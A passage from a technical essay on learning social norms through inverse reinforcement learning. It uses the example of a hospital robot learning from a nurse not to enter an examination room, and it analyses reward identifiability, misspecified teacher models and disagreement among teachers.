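with equality for the originally best actions and for no others. At the fork, this only requires entering to fall short of the detour.

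If the learner sees only the nurse's walks and not her full policy, the condition applies only in the states she visits. The rewards inside the examination room could then be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worth going in.

A Boltzmann-rational teacher reveals more about the reward function than an optimal one because the frequency of her mistakes depends on how much reward they lose. Comparisons with occasional errors likewise reveal more than error-free ones. For example, a nurse might rank four trips without error: passing the open door safely, taking the detour, cutting through the room, and stumbling in while trying to pass. The trips are worth 6.56, 5.31, 8.1 − c and 6.56 − c, so she ranks them in that order for every c above 2.79. But the robot should risk passing the door only if c is below 12.5, and her ranking doesn't show whether it is.

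She could settle it by comparing gambles, such as the detour versus a 90% chance of passing safely and a 10% chance of stumbling in. According to Skalse and colleagues, error-free comparisons of all such gambles determine the reward as precisely as Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete trips do, except that they leave its scale unknown. But in some environments, error-free comparisons of partial trips don't give enough information even to find the best policy.

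Unlimited data is a demanding condition. If c is 10 and β is 1, the nurse cuts through the room about once in 1,360 trips. If c is 20, she does so about once in 30 million trips, which would take 57 years on average even if she made a trip every minute. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much each signal reveals in a data set of realistic size.

### What a second kind of signal adds

Combining two signals leaves only the ambiguity they share, so the combination determines more than either alone if each rules out something the other cannot. Skalse and colleagues give Q-values and the returns of complete trips as an example. Q-values rule out shaping but leave redistribution open, while returns rule out redistribution but leave some shaping open. A change to the reward that affects neither signal would have to be a shaping that adds nothing on average to any action. With discounting, this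 requires a potential of 0 in every reachable state, so the two signals together fix the reward of every reachable step.

Demonstrations and advantage scores are not complementary in this way. Under the Boltzmann model, the best action in a state has an advantage of 0, so the learner can calculate the advantage of any other action from how often the teacher takes it:

Adv*(s, a) = (1/β) · log[π(a | s) / π(best action | s)]

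A nurse with a penalty of 5 and β = 1 enters on 9.85% of her trips and takes the detour on 90.15%. The logarithm of the ratio of entries to detours is −2.2, which equals the score she would give the robot for entering if she rated advantages under the best policy. A robot that already knows her frequencies therefore learns nothing new from the score. Scores relative to the robot's current policy don't narrow down the reward function further either, as long as the robot knows that policy, because they don't rule out the same redistribution and shaping.

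In practice the scores help a lot, because they cover actions that no demonstrator takes. With a penalty of 10, the robot would have to observe about 1,360 walks to see one violation, and many more to estimate how often violations occur. If it proposes to enter instead, a single accurate score of −7.2 provides the same information. The scores help because the number of demonstrations is limited, so they should help most with strong prohibitions, which people hardly ever break.

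If the demonstrator is strictly optimal, advantage scores add information even with unlimited demonstrations. Her detours are consistent with any penalty above 2.79, while an advantage score of −2.2 shows that it is 5. Demonstrations are redundant if the learner has all the advantages, since these determine which actions are best.

None of these combinations corrects the misreading of the hospital norm. A robot could have unlimited Boltzmann-rational walks from the fork, unlimited advantage scores and an exact rating of every complete trip, and still believe the offence is leaving the room, because the short route is worth 3.1 under both readings.

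Ratings of trips that start inside the room would expose the error. From there the goal is worth 9 under the true reward, but only 3.44 if leaving has a reward of −5.56. The nurse could also compare part of a trip with doing nothing. A Boltzmann-rational nurse with β = 1 would choose one step into the room over no step 0.7% of the time if entering has a reward of −5, and half the time if its reward is 0. This works only if she ignores where the step leads. Scoring the immediate reward of each step would be even more direct, with −5 for entering and 0 for leaving.

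### Fewer features and fewer changes

A learner can also narrow the candidates by making assumptions about the reward function. The usual assumption is that a short list of features describes it. If the list for the fork contains "reached the goal" and "entered during an examination", the robot has no way to express a charge for leaving, and the ambiguity disappears. If the designer lists "left during an examination" as well, the walks determine only a combination of the two charges:

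charge for entering + 0.9 × charge for leaving = 5

Charges of 5 and 0 satisfy this, as do charges of 0 and 5.56 or 2 and 3.33. A designer who lists only the feature for leaving would fit the nurse's behaviour perfectly but infer the wrong norm.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward functions that need the fewest features, without assuming that the designer knows them. This preference may favour the true reward function at the fork. If a robot can wait inside the room, the version that penalises leaving also needs a penalty of 0.56 for waiting, whereas the true version needs only a penalty for entering.

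They also let the reward change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse. For a teacher who maximises reward plus some randomness in her choices, all the reward functions that fit her policy have the form

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ · expected value of ν_{t+1}(s′)

where ν_t(s) is the value of the state at time t. Any choice of values gives a reward function that fits, provided the values are 0 after the last step. With 50 states and 100 time steps, the learner has 5,000 numbers to choose freely.

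To select among them, Shehab and colleagues look for the reward function that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each period for as long as one fixed reward function can explain it. They prove that this finds the fewest possible changes in polynomial time. Assuming few changes suits a norm that begins when an examination starts and stops when it ends, since that requires only two changes. The assumption works poorly when a norm changes gradually, as when a ward expects a little more quiet with every hour of the evening. The true reward function then changes repeatedly, but the algorithm will return a history with fewer changes if one fits.

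### Other buildings and other discount factors

Demonstrations in several environments can narrow the range of possible penalties without assumptions about features. If a strictly optimal nurse takes a 12-step detour in one building but cuts through the room in another, where the detour takes 13 steps, her penalty must lie between 4.96 and 5.28. The robot finds an upper bound only if she sometimes chooses to enter, as with questions about longer and shorter detours.

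Demonstrations from the hospital with longer corridors don't rule out the penalty for leaving, however, because robots and nurses enter and leave the room in the same way in both hospitals, so the shaped reward fits both. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that demonstrations in "sufficiently different" environments can recover the reward up to a constant when the demonstrators behave as maximum entropy IRL assumes. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second would produce the same false reward.

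A sticking door would make the environments differ enough at the fork to distinguish the two reward functions. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and action, so that the penalty of 5 applies to trying to enter, and in a third hospital the door stays shut half the time. Each failed attempt still incurs the penalty under the true reward, but not under the version that penalizes leaving. A Boltzmann-rational nurse with β = 1 would try the door on 2% of her visits to the fork under the true reward and 20% under the other version, although both predict 10% in the first hospital.

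Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations for one reward function under two different discount factors can also determine it up to a constant. With a discount factor of 0.7 in the first hospital, a nurse who minds entering would take the detour 78% of the time, and one who minds leaving would take it 54% of the time, because the penalty for leaving comes later and now counts for less. If the other rewards are known, the two discount factors give the learner two equations for the two unknown penalties.

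*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies experts who share a reward function but differ in their environments and discount factors. The assumption of a shared reward function is doubtful for norms. Two nurses in different hospitals may have learned different rules, and a robot that assumed their rules were the same would explain their different behaviour with a reward function that neither holds. The robot must also know each person's discount factor, which people can't easily report.

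### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually solve the problem by choosing a reference action in every state and fixing its reward in advance. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the reference action is replacement, whose cost the researcher specifies. Magnac and Thesmar proved that fixing the reference rewards determines every other reward if the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known, and Kang sets out their proof.

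The proof starts with the ratio of choice probabilities, which gives the difference between each action's Q-value and the reference action's. The known reward of the reference action then gives an equation with only one solution for the state values. With those values, the learner can calculate the remaining Q-values and subtract the discounted value of the next state from each to get that action's reward.

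For the hospital robot, the reference action could be waiting, with a reward of 0 everywhere. This rules out the penalty for leaving, because that version of the reward function gives a reward of −0.56 for waiting in the room. It also rules out all other shaping, since a potential Φ(s) changes the reward for staying in the same state by −0.1 × Φ(s), which is 0 only if Φ(s) is 0.

The choice of reference action can distort the learned norms, even though it doesn't limit the behaviour that the reward function can explain. Kang calls it a normalisation and not a restriction, because some reward function of this form can explain any preferences between actions. But suppose staff also object to anyone lingering in the room, and the true reward for waiting there is −1. To make it 0, the learner has to give the room a potential of −10. It then learns a reward of −14 for entering and 10 for leaving.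 The robot behaves correctly in that hospital, but the learned penalty for entering is nearly three times the true one, and nobody intended a reward for leaving.

Machine-learning researchers have instead tried to learn which part of the reward is shaping. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) trains a program to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, and splits the program's score into a reward and a potential. Kang argues that this recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, the states are well enough connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. The first condition is a serious restriction for norms. A reward that depends only on the state can penalise each step spent in the examination room, but it treats polite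 and blunt speech alike unless the state records how the robot spoke.

### Scores on an unknown scale

All the calculations with scores assumed that the nurse's numbers are in the same units as the robot's reward. If she multiplies advantages by an unknown factor m before she reports them, a score of −2.2 for entering gives

c = 2.79 + 2.2 / m

The penalty is 3.9 if m is 2, 5 if m is 1 and 7.2 if m is 0.5. Any value above 2.79 is possible, which the robot could already conclude from an optimal detour, so the number she entered is now no more informative than the word "wrong".

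The nurse's score for a behaviour of known value would be enough to recover the scale m. The route through the storeroom breaks no norm and loses 2.18, all from delay. If the nurse gives it −1.1, then m is about a half and the penalty for entering is about 7.1. This assumes that she rates wasted time and broken norms on the same scale, and Malle and colleagues doubt that the two are comparable. If she barely notices slow routes but scolds every intrusion, the norm would look stronger than it is.

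Even a known penalty does not determine the deontic force. In the hospital table, the penalty is the size of the force multiplied by κ, the factor that converts force into reward. A penalty of 5 could represent a force of −0.9 with κ = 5.56 or a force of −0.5 with κ = 10. If several norms share the same κ, the robot can compare their strengths. From a penalty of 4.5 for entering and 3 for making noise, it can infer that the norm against entering is 1.5 times as strong as the norm against noise, but not whether either is close to an absolute ban.

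Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a similar problem in reward models for language models. They assume that each answer has an average quality r and a spread s, because judgements of it vary. Comparisons between answers cannot determine either. Adding the same amount to every r changes none of the predicted choices, and neither does multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number. Their remedy is to ask, for each answer, whether its quality exceeds two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of "yes", then

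s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁

Everyday words could provide such thresholds for norms. Suppose "frowned upon" begins at a severity of 0.3 and "forbidden" at 0.8. If 98% of staff say that walking in on an examination is at least frowned upon and 63% say it is forbidden, the average severity is 0.90 and the spread is 0.29. This average corresponds to a force of −0.9, and the robot could then work out κ from the penalty.

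The result depends on everyone placing the words at the same points, which is plausible because people in earlier studies largely agreed on how strong the words were. It is less clear that automatically chosen thresholds would work. Fang and colleagues took their labels from existing reward models and language-model judges, and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the scores. With norms, that would label a rule "forbidden" just because it was stricter than most others in the data, even in a workplace with no strict rules.

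### A constant can matter when tasks end

Several of these methods recover the reward only up to an added constant, so the learned reward may differ from the true one by the same number k at every step. This is harmless for a robot that works without end, because every course of action gains the same total discounted reward (10k with a discount factor of 0.9) and their order stays the same.

Because a delivery ends, adding a constant k to the reward at each step can change the robot's best choice, since the robot receives k more times on a longer trip. At the fork, the short route takes three steps and adds 2.71k, while the detour takes seven and adds 5.22k. If k is −1 and c is 5, the short route is worth 0.39 and the detour 0.10, so the robot enters the room. If k is +2, waiting forever is worth 20, so a robot that can wait never finishes, like the earlier robot that paced outside the door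 for praise. Such a shift is normally equivalent to shaping with a constant potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged, but that equivalence fails here because the potential must be 0 at the goal.

Learners are most likely to pick up a stray constant when all the trips they compare have the same length, because the constant then cancels out. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat such a constant as the only ambiguity that comparisons leave when the teacher has a single objective. They show that this no longer holds if the teacher weighs several objectives and may answer that two trips are incomparable, as a nurse might when one trip is faster and the other more courteous.

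Trips of different lengths contain evidence about the constant, but in one building the learner can mistake the constant for part of the norm. The table shows three combinations that, with β = 1, explain the nurse's behaviour in the first hospital equally well.

| Constant per step | Penalty c | Detours in the first hospital | Detours in the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.5 | 90% | 3% |
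| 0 | 5 | 90% | 31% |
| +1 | 2.5 | 90% | 87% |

The combination with the largest penalty predicts the most violations in the second hospital because each extra step in the longer corridor reduces the robot's reward by 1. A designer who knows that ordinary steps carry no reward can set the constant to 0. Otherwise, the robot needs demonstrations from both buildings to distinguish a penalty for walking in on patients from a reward for taking long corridors.

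## What happens when the teacher is modelled wrongly

So far the robot has known how the nurse produces her signals, for example that β is 1 and her discount factor is 0.9. In practice it has to assume such things, and some of its assumptions will be wrong. This is called misspecification, and it can do more harm than the teacher's own failings. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared learners that had the right model of an irrational teacher with learners that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational one. In random MDPs and a driving task, the wrong model reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards far more than the differences between types of irrationality did.

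### Slips and lapses

Random mistakes do no lasting harm if the robot knows how often to expect them. If it assumes the wrong β, it explains the nurse's record with the wrong penalty:

inferred c = 2.79 + (nurse's β / assumed β) × (c − 2.79)

Suppose the true penalty c is 8 and the nurse's β is 1, so she cuts through the examination room about once in 185 trips. A robot that assumes β = 2 overestimates how careful she is, attributes her slips to a milder norm, and infers a penalty of 5.4. In the second hospital, where only a penalty above 5.81 would keep it out, it enters the examination room. A robot that assumes β = 0.5 infers a penalty of 13.2 and is too cautious. It refuses the route past the open door, which carries a 10% chance of stumbling in, although the nurse would take it.

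The robot can detect this error from the nurse's scores. If she rates entering by its advantage under the best policy, she scores it −5.2, which implies c = 8 whatever her β is. The robot can then work out β from her walks. It may need a separate β for each kind of signal, since someone who walks carefully may still give hasty instructions.

Some slips don't depend on the stakes. Suppose the nurse is distracted on 2% of her trips and then picks a route at random. She will enter the room on about 1% of trips however strict the norm is, and a robot that assumes β = 1 will infer a penalty of about 7.4. It would infer almost the same penalty whether the true one was 10 or 200.

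### Short-sighted and overconfident teachers

If the robot is wrong about the nurse's discount factor, it can overestimate or underestimate the strength of a norm. In this table, the true penalty is 5, β is 1, and the robot always assumes a discount factor of 0.9.

| Nurse's discount factor | Penalty at which she would switch to the detour | Penalty the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 7.4 |
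| 0.9 | 2.79 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.72 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 6.9 |

A patient nurse hardly minds the longer corridor, and a very short-sighted one hardly values reaching the goal by either route. Neither is much tempted by the short cut, so the robot infers a stronger norm than they hold. The nurse with a discount factor of 0.7 is more tempted than the robot's model predicts, so the robot underestimates the strength of her norm. Discounting also caused problems in Hsiung and colleagues' simulation, where the robot interpreted a long-term judgement as an immediate one.

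Chan and colleagues give the example of a grid with a large reward far away and a smaller one nearby. A teacher who plans only four steps ahead heads for the smaller reward because she doesn't consider the larger one. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

A teacher may also misjudge what her actions will lead to. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) model the illusion of control, in which people underestimate the role of chance, by raising each outcome's probability to a power and rescaling. With a power of 2, the nurse treats the 10% chance of stumbling into the room as 1.2%, and she will risk the open door unless c is above about 100. A robot that thinks she knows the true odds will conclude from this that c is below 12.5, and so can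 mistake a strict norm for a mild one.

The robot can also be wrong about which options she had. If the door of the examination room is locked, her detour is not evidence of a norm, but a robot that doesn't know this could still raise its odds of a ban by a factor of up to 17 after each detour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which errors of this kind were sometimes catastrophic.

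### Teachers who are still learning

A new nurse may not know the norm yet. Suppose she walks as if the penalty c were 0 on her first 20 trips, then learns the rule and walks as if c were 5. A robot that assumes she used the same penalty throughout infers a value of 3.8 from her first 100 trips and 4.8 from her first 1,000. It could discard the early trips, but only if it could identify when she learned the rule. Otherwise it might attribute the change in her behaviour to a change in the ward's norms.

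*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out which actions are best. It first models her as a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average reward she loses per step, compared with acting optimally from the start, shrinks towards zero. An observer can keep track of her best action by predicting that she will repeat her last one, but no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of the reward function. The proof uses a learner who always takes the same action. She has no regret whether the other actions are worthless or just as good as hers, so the observer can't tell which is true.

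Their second model is a learner who chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to her current estimates, which gradually approach the truth. The observer counts her choices and converts the frequencies into values:

estimated value of a = (1/β) · log(share of choices that were a) + constant

Part of the error is due to chance and part to her early mistakes. The bounds on both parts shrink as the record grows, but they are also divided by the frequency of the rarest action. At the fork, this multiplies them by about 10 if c is 5 and by about 1,360 if c is 10, so the guarantee is weakest for strict norms.

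These results are theoretical and assume that the learner sees the reward for each action she takes. But a nurse who interrupts an examination may get only a look from the doctor, rather than a reward she can observe directly.

### Teachers who exaggerate

In Ho and colleagues' experiments, people seemed to use rewards and punishments as messages, and a teacher may exaggerate a message so that the learner remembers it. Suppose the nurse enters −10 for a move that she would honestly rate −2.2. A robot that takes the number literally infers a penalty of 12.8 instead of 5 and therefore refuses the route past the open door.

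She can also exaggerate in her walks. With c = 5 and β = 1 she would normally cut through the room on one trip in ten, but she might avoid it whenever the robot is watching. After 100 such walks, the evidence favours a penalty of 10 over one of 5 by nearly 30,000 to 1.

If the robot halves a nurse's scores to allow for exaggeration, it will underestimate the penalty when she isn't exaggerating. If it assumes that she chose every walk as a lesson, it will mistake one careless entry for deliberate permission. A literal reading may be the worse mistake in an emergency, but for most prohibitions it is the safer one, because a robot that is too strict wastes time, while one that is too lax walks in on patients.

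### Allowances for a clumsy robot

How people correct a robot also depends on how competent it seems. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole. Without help, the clumsy version would have succeeded in 25% of attempts and the skilled version in 75%. The researchers told participants that the arm was learning from them, but its movements followed a fixed plan.

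People let fewer of the skilled robot's mistakes pass, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and let more pass. The last two rows of the table use Bayes' rule to convert the average rates into evidence.

| | Clumsy robot | Skilled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people failed to correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Correct attempts that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| What a correction implies | 44 to 1 that the robot was wrong | 10 to 1 that the robot was wrong |
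| What silence implies | 9 to 1 that the robot was right | 32 to 1 that the robot was right |

When the arm's movements were direct or made its goal obvious, people also stepped in earlier with the skilled robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the skilled robot to a higher standard and gave the clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. If nurses do the same with norms, a robot that takes silence as approval will most underestimate how much a norm matters while the robot still breaks that norm often. A robot that keeps one fixed model of the nurse as the robot improves will also start to give her corrections too much weight.

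Wang and colleagues instead conclude that silence is a less reliable endorsement when the robot is skilled. They report that 7.1% of the skilled robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 4.1% of the clumsy robot's. Those figures don't fit their other results, because the success rates they set and the first two rows of the table imply about 1% for the skilled robot and 26% for the clumsy one. The study also had only ten people in each of its six conditions, and putting a shape in the wrong hole breaks no norm, so the direction of the effect is more useful here than its size.

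### Why behaviour alone is not enough

One might hope that the robot could learn the nurse's habits of thought along with her norms. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The nurse's detour fits at least three descriptions:

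- She minds entering the room and plans well.
- She cares about nothing and takes the detour by fixed habit.
- She would love to enter the room, but always does the opposite of what she wants.

When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and show that this remedy doesn't help. Any program that contains the nurse's planner and reward function can also compute her policy. A few more lines turn that policy into a fixed habit with no reward, so the habit is always among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines, so the third description is about as simple as the first. They also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of human biases is much more complex than the fixed habit.

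Watching the nurse in other buildings may not help, because the reversed planner fits her behaviour there too. Adding scores doesn't remove the problem either, since pressing a button is also behaviour, and a contrary nurse could press −1 for moves she likes. The robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as "people criticise what they think is wrong", which it can't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's motives and mistakes, so people must share such assumptions.

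The theorem is a strong objection to a robot that assumes nothing about its teachers. A norm learner with a Boltzmann model has already ruled out the contrary nurse, so the main concern is how much error a somewhat wrong model causes.

### When small errors stay small

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows when a wrong model of the teacher is harmless. In the paper, a learned reward function counts as good enough if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This happens exactly when the two differ only by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and positive scaling. A Boltzmann model with the wrong settings then does no harm if the teacher behaves as the model predicts for some reward function that ranks policies in the same order as the true one.

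This test can't detect a wrong β, because a nurse with β = 1, a goal worth 10 and a penalty of 8 behaves just like one with β = 2, a goal worth 5 and a penalty of 4. If the robot learns both the goal's value and the penalty from several junctions, it gets their ratio right even with the wrong β and stays out of the room in the second hospital. It inferred a penalty of 5.4 earlier only because the designer had fixed the goal at 10. A designer who is unsure of β should let the robot learn the goal's value too, or fit β from another signal.

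In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measure how large the errors can get, using a distance between 0 and 1 that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. A wrong discount factor could cause such errors through potential shaping. A potential in the examination room cancels out only if the nurse and the robot discount equally. If their discount factors differ by 0.01, a potential of 500 leaves a remainder of 5, as large as the norm itself, and the potential can be any size. A designer can rule this out by allowing the inferred reward to contain only a penalty for entering.

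Hong and colleagues begin with a similar warning but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They prove that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, for any data set there is a teacher who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount but leads the learner to a badly wrong reward. This teacher departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which a real person is unlikely to do.

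Their positive result requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards everywhere as the reward parameters change, by at least some constant K. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises must not become attractive again. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2 / K) × average divergence between the teacher's policy and the model

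The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For the nurse with a discount factor of 0.7, it is about 0.06. If the robot considers only penalties from 0 to 5, K is about 0.023 and the formula limits the error to 2.3. The actual error was 0.9. If the robot considers penalties up to 20, K falls to about 0.00000003, because the likelihood of a detour is almost flat for large penalties. The limit on the error is then nearly 2,000, so the guarantee is useful for moderate norms but not for strict ones.

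Skalse and Abate object that this condition is hard to interpret and that the result assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which is rare in practice. They also object to measuring error by the difference between reward parameters. At the fork, penalties of 2.7 and 2.9 are close but lead to different routes, while penalties of 10 and 1,000 lead to the same route.

Hong and colleagues' experiments support the hopeful view for fairly simple tasks. They simulated short-sighted and overconfident teachers on three grids, and teachers who misunderstood the physics or had too little practice in Lunar Lander. In every case, small differences between the teacher and the learner's model of the teacher led to small errors in the reward. They also collected Lunar Lander flights from 10 people, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As they made the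 learner's model more like these people, the reward error fell steadily. Each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the learner had much less to get wrong than it would with a table of norms.

### One bad signal among four

A learner with several kinds of feedback might use the good signals to make up for a bad one. Baur and colleagues tested this with MAVRL by corrupting the simulated feedback while the learner still assumed it was sound. They made the preferences and demonstrations almost random, setting β to 0.01 and 0.1 where the learner assumed 5 and 10. They also added noise to the ratings and made the simulated supervisor much slower to stop the agent than the learner expected.

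The table shows how much of its normal performance each learner kept on the cliff, sparse-reward and trap grids, in that order, averaged over 10 runs.

| Corrupted signal | Learner with that signal alone | Learner with all four signals |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 79%, 25%, 55% | 90%, 90%, 96% |
| Demonstrations | 19%, 10%, 93% | 38%, 50%, 77% |
| Ratings | 72%, 51%, 59% | 100%, 100%, 105% |
| Stops | 35%, 22%, 100% | 100%, 90%, 105% |
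| All four | – | 43%, 50%, 56% |

The combined learner kept at least 90% of its performance when preferences, ratings or stops were bad. Bad demonstrations did far more damage, and on the first two grids they did about as much harm as corrupting all the data. The damage was smaller on the trap grid, but the learner with demonstrations alone had little to lose there because it scored only 46.5 out of 100 with sound data.

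The learner's high assumed β probably explains why a single demonstration on these grids could do so much harm. Suppose the robot at the fork assumes β = 10 and sees the nurse carelessly cut through the room once. Under that assumption, the chance of her doing this if c were 5 is about one in 4 billion. The robot therefore concludes that there is no effective norm, even if she also gives it a score of −2.2 for entering and it assumes the same noise of 1 as before. About six such scores would be needed to keep the robot out of the room. With β = 1, one score is enough, and the robot estimates c at 4.2.

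This is a warning for a norm learner that relies on instruction, because an instruction is a one-step demonstration and is usually modelled with the same likelihood. If the nurse says "go through" when she means "go round", a robot that assumes she is nearly perfect may drop the norm. If the robot instead allowed a 10% chance that any instruction is wrong, the mistake would have less effect, and in this example one score would barely outweigh it.

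Baur and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards still worked when the environment changed. They kept each reward model fixed and trained new policies on it under altered conditions:

- On the cliff and trap grids, up to 80% of the agent's actions were random.
- In Acrobot, a task with a swinging two-part arm, the two parts had different lengths.
- In Lunar Lander, gravity and wind were stronger.

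On the grids and in Acrobot, performance fell more slowly with all four signals than with single signals or direct imitation of the expert. In Lunar Lander, imitation failed badly, while the learners using all four signals or demonstrations alone held up much better. Learning a reward function therefore helped the agents adapt to new conditions. But these conditions only made it harder to move or steer. Unlike the longer corridor in the second hospital, they didn't make a forbidden short cut more tempting, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the agents had learned how strong a prohibition was.

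Human errors are also likely to differ from the simulated ones. A nurse with β = 0.1 and c = 5 would take the detour only 55% of the time, which is far more erratic than anyone who works on the ward. But her mistakes would be random and unrelated to mistakes in her ratings, so the robot could use the accurate signals to correct them. A false belief, such as thinking that an examination is still in progress, affects all of a nurse's signals at once, so the robot could not detect the error from any of them.

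## Teachers who disagree, and the difference between a norm and a preference

So far the robot has learned from one nurse, and each method has estimated the penalty she personally puts on walking in on an examination. But a norm is something a community demands and follows, so even a perfect estimate of her penalty may not describe one. She might take the detour because staff expect it of each other, or because she likes the view from the long corridor. If both motives are equally strong, her walks are equally likely under either. Malle and colleagues raise this objection to reward learning in general. A reward function doesn't separate other people's preferences from their community's norms unless the designer adds further distinctions, and even sophisticated inverse reinforcement learners don't separate the two.

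Watching more people helps distinguish a norm from a preference more than watching one person for longer. Suppose half the staff would always take the long corridor because they prefer it, and 95% would always take it if there were a norm. Seeing one nurse take it eight times favours a norm by only 1.9 to 1, because that nurse's preference could explain all eight detours, while seeing eight nurses take it once each favours a norm by 170 to 1.

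A widespread preference, like taking milk in coffee, could still pass this test. To tell a norm from a preference, the robot needs evidence that people demand the behaviour from each other. Criticism of the robot is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone training a robot may correct it to suit her own taste. If she scolds a colleague for walking in, she more likely believes the rule applies to everyone.

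### What pooling does

Suppose half the nurses put the entry penalty c at 0 and half put it at 10, and the robot fits one reward function to all their signals. If they score entering by its immediate reward, the scores are 0 and −10, and the best single estimate of c is 5, which no nurse holds. More data only narrows the range around 5. After 100 scores the standard error is 0.5, so two standard errors either side gives a range of 4 to 6. The robot also treats the disagreement as noise, although each nurse is consistent.

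Other signals from the same nurses lead to different estimates:

| Pooled signal | Estimate of c | 7-step detour | 15-step detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, with β = 1 | 2.9 | goes round | enters |
| Scores for the immediate reward | 5 | goes round | enters |
| Scores for the advantage under each nurse's best policy | 6.4 | goes round | goes round |
| Right-or-wrong judgements | none, because they cancel out | depends on the prior | depends on the prior |

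Another problem with pooled comparisons is what *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls "hidden context", which includes anything the learner doesn't see that affects people's answers, such as which nurse is answering. The paper proves that standard preference learning then ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the others.

With this rule, adding an option can reverse the order of two others. Suppose 60% of nurses hold c = 0, 40% hold c = 10, and all answer without error. If the robot asks them to compare only entering and the detour, entering wins with 60%. Now suppose it adds waiting outside forever, which is worth 0, and asks about each pair equally often. The lenient nurses rank entering first, then the detour, then waiting. The strict nurses rank the detour first, then waiting, then entering. Entering now wins 60%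 of its comparisons and the detour wins 70%, so the detour comes first, although no nurse has changed how she ranks the two.

### Separate rewards and shared averages

The robot could avoid blending the two groups by learning a separate reward function for each teacher. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains one reward model on each teacher's comparisons, then trains six policies that weight the teachers differently. Each person can choose the policy that suits them best.

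The researchers tested LEMUR on four simulated control tasks with scripted teachers who wanted different things, such as fast running or slow, energy-saving movement. A single reward model trained on everyone's feedback made no progress, and neither did an agent trained on the average of the separate rewards. LEMUR came closest to matching an agent trained on the true rewards, but the scoring favoured it. Each teacher's result came from whichever of its six policies served that teacher best, while the pooled methods had only one policy each. The only human teachers were the researchers themselves.

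Offering a choice of policies works better for preferences than for norms. The robot can bring each nurse her coffee the way she likes it, but it can't both enter the examination room and stay out. If it gives the strict nurses' reward function a weight of w and the lenient nurses' a weight of 1 − w, the combined penalty for entering is 10w. The robot then goes around the room in the first hospital if w is above 0.28 and in the second if w is above 0.58. The nurses' feedback doesn't determine w, and equal weights give the earlier penalty of 5 again.

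A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling and separation. It assumes that each nurse's penalty varies around a community mean μ with a standard deviation of τ. If a nurse's scores have noise σ and she has given n of them, the estimate of her penalty is

k × (penalty implied by her average score) + (1 − k) × μ, with k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

In the evenly split ward, μ and τ are both 5. With a noise of 1 and one score per nurse, k is 0.96, so the model estimates a penalty of 9.8 for the strict nurses and 0.2 for the lenient ones. In a ward where penalties vary little around 5, with τ at 0.5, k is only 0.2. If one nurse's score there implies a penalty of 10, the model estimates hers at 6 and treats the other 4 as noise.

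The spread τ is also evidence of whether there is a norm at all, since people who share a norm should differ less than people with different tastes. But if σ is unknown and each nurse gives only one score, the robot can't separate disagreement from noise, so it needs repeated scores from the same nurses. The model also predicts a penalty near 5 for the next nurse in the split ward, because a normal distribution peaks at its mean, whereas a model with two groups would predict 0 or 10.

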